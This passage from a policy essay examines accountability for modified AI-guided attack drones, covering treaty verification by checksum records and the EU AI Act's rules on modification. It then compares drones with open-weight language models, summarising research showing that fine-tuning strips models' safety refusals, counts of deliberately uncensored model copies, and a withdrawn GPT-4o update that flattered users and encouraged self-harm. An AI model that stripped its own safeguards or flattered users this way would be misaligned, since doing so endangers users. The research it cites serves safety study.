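Competition weakens that force. Six companies passed the ministry's trial of guidance modules in September 2026, so a unit that one vendor refuses can try five others. Bigun has doubts about how far a developer's control extends. "I think we created the monster," he told The New York Times, adding that he was not sure where it would go.

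Defenders of developer duties can therefore fairly point out that control has moved to other companies, but those companies have less reason to use it cautiously. DJI loses little if a Russian brigade dislikes its restrictions, whereas a module maker whose customers are at the front may lose most of its sales if its product blocks an attack that a competitor's product would carry out.

### Rules that rest on design

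A rule that permits or forbids a weapon based on its design has the same weakness as the developer argument, because someone can change the design after inspection. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) described this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, long before units began adding guidance modules to FPV drones. They considered a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled and semi-autonomous ones. If an allowed weapon can already track and rank targets, they wrote, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. Other armed vehicles with good sensors and computers might need only new software.

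They concluded that inspectors could hardly ever prove that a weapon has no autonomous option, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They hoped that states would struggle to hide the large development and testing programmes that powerful autonomous weapons would need. Small drones weaken that hope. If Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar is true, a test with ten quadcopters stayed out of public view for about two years.

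Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking how a state had used its weapons. The operator's console would save the images the operator saw and the commands they gave. A sealed device, whose workings would be public, would store a time-stamped checksum of this record. The state would keep the record secret, and international inspectors would collect only the checksums. If someone later suspected that a machine had chosen a target, the state would hand over the record of that attack, and the inspectors could check it against the stored checksum to see whether anyone had altered it.

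This proposal suits modified weapons better than a design inspection because it works whatever software the drone carries. In the invented incident, it would give good evidence that pilot E marked a truck. It would not show the lock sliding to the van, since that happened after the link had failed. The proposal also includes a second device on the weapon, but on an FPV drone that device would usually be destroyed. Registering each weapon, another part of the proposal, would be a huge task. Ukraine expected to produce 4.5 million drones in 2025, so officials would have had to register more than 12,000 a day.

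A cheaper version would put the device only on the pilot's console, which survives the attack. If the drone also sent the console a checksum of its software before take-off, the record would link each attack to a software version. Altered software could report a false checksum, so this would be more useful to honest units than for catching dishonest ones.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to weapons, but weapon regulators could learn from its rule on modification. Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its "provider", the party that must make sure it meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems are those used in areas where errors could seriously harm people. Someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider.

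*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the text in force since July 2026. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the purpose the provider assessed. After a substantial modification, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes".

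In the incident, a rule like this would have required firm B to tell the workshop that its lock sometimes moved when vehicles overlapped. Commander F might then have kept the drone off the road. Planning also helps under the test for a substantial modification. If firm A had tested its drone with the three most popular guidance modules and published the results, a workshop that fitted one of them as described would have stayed within the original assessment.

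However, the Act does not cover AI systems that are supplied or used only for military purposes, whether or not anyone has modified them. If an army retrained a Dutch company's vehicle-recognition program solely for attack drones, that version would fall outside the Act, although the Act would still cover the same program when a city used it to count traffic. Ukraine is not an EU member in any case. Even for civilian systems, practical experience with the Act is limited, because the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

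A military version would need two changes. Under the Act, a provider that has clearly prohibited changing its system into a high-risk one owes the modifier no documentation or help. If weapons law copied this exception, a drone maker could label its product "do not modify" and withhold what it knows about dangerous failures. The Act also gives whoever makes the modification all the duties of a provider, which a workshop with a handful of technicians could not meet. It would be more realistic to make the workshop responsible for testing what it changed, and leave the maker responsible for the rest and for disclosing known faults.

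The Act normally requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical help. It exempts people who publish tools or components under an open-source licence, unless they publish general-purpose AI models. That seems sensible for a project like ArduPilot, whose developers cannot know who has installed its code.

### Downloadable AI models

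Developers of open-weight AI models also lose control of what they release, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can change how a model responds by training it further (fine-tuning).

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards survive tampering. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and scored how fully each model then complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. They counted only changes that left the model's general ability largely intact. At least one kind of tampering pushed the score above 0.74 in every model, including the five that had extra defences against tampering.

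Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them laborious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes open-weight models as hard for a single developer to control. These works are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper also co-wrote *TamperBench*, but the experimental result is broad and other researchers can repeat it with the published code.

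According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and commonly used. The software update for tanks covered in tyres carries the same kind of risk.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a limit can last. The researchers removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, so the models never learned it. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, while these models resisted up to 10,000 steps on the missing material. But the models could still use the information when someone supplied it with a question. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

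Units add guidance modules to plain FPV drones so that the drones can follow a target, a function the maker left out. A missing function is harder to add than a disabled one is to re-enable, but this difference disappears once someone sells the function as an add-on.

A developer who discovers a problem after releasing a model's weights cannot recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

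Deleting an original model also leaves its copies in place. On one sharing site, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models. Three accounts had produced about half of the copies, so control had partly moved to the holders of those accounts here as well.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers need to set the margin of safety differently before release because they can do so little afterward. A module maker could apply this principle by assuming that units will fit its product to the wrong drone. It might design the module to refuse a lock if its first few steering commands do not produce the expected movement.

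A language model's refusals are part of its weights, so fine-tuning can remove them directly. The main safeguard in a semi-autonomous drone is that a pilot chooses the target, which depends on ordinary program code, the pilot's controls and the unit's orders. *TamperBench* therefore does not show how easily someone could remove the pilot's decision from a particular module.

The encouraging result from *Deep Ignorance* also transfers poorly, because it concerns specialised knowledge that a model needs a great deal of text to learn. Recognising a truck is a common task that free software already does. A module maker that left people or buses out of its training pictures would therefore probably delay a determined programmer much less.

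In other ways, drones are easier to control than AI models. Each modified drone needs parts, a technician and some time at a workbench. By their own figures, the volunteers behind the 1001 firmware modified roughly 17,000 drones a month in spring 2025, while people can download a popular model millions of times in a month. Attack drones are also destroyed in use, so if suppliers correct a dangerous fault, the faulty version will largely disappear from the front as units launch their old stock. A copy of a model lasts for as long as someone keeps the file.

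The people who modify a drone are also easier to identify than those who alter a model. Anyone can download and change a model anonymously, but a technician in a brigade's workshop belongs to a chain of command, and in Ukraine a commander has to sign for the parts the technician adds. A state can give these people duties and check whether they carry them out, even if the drone's maker is abroad and no longer controls it.
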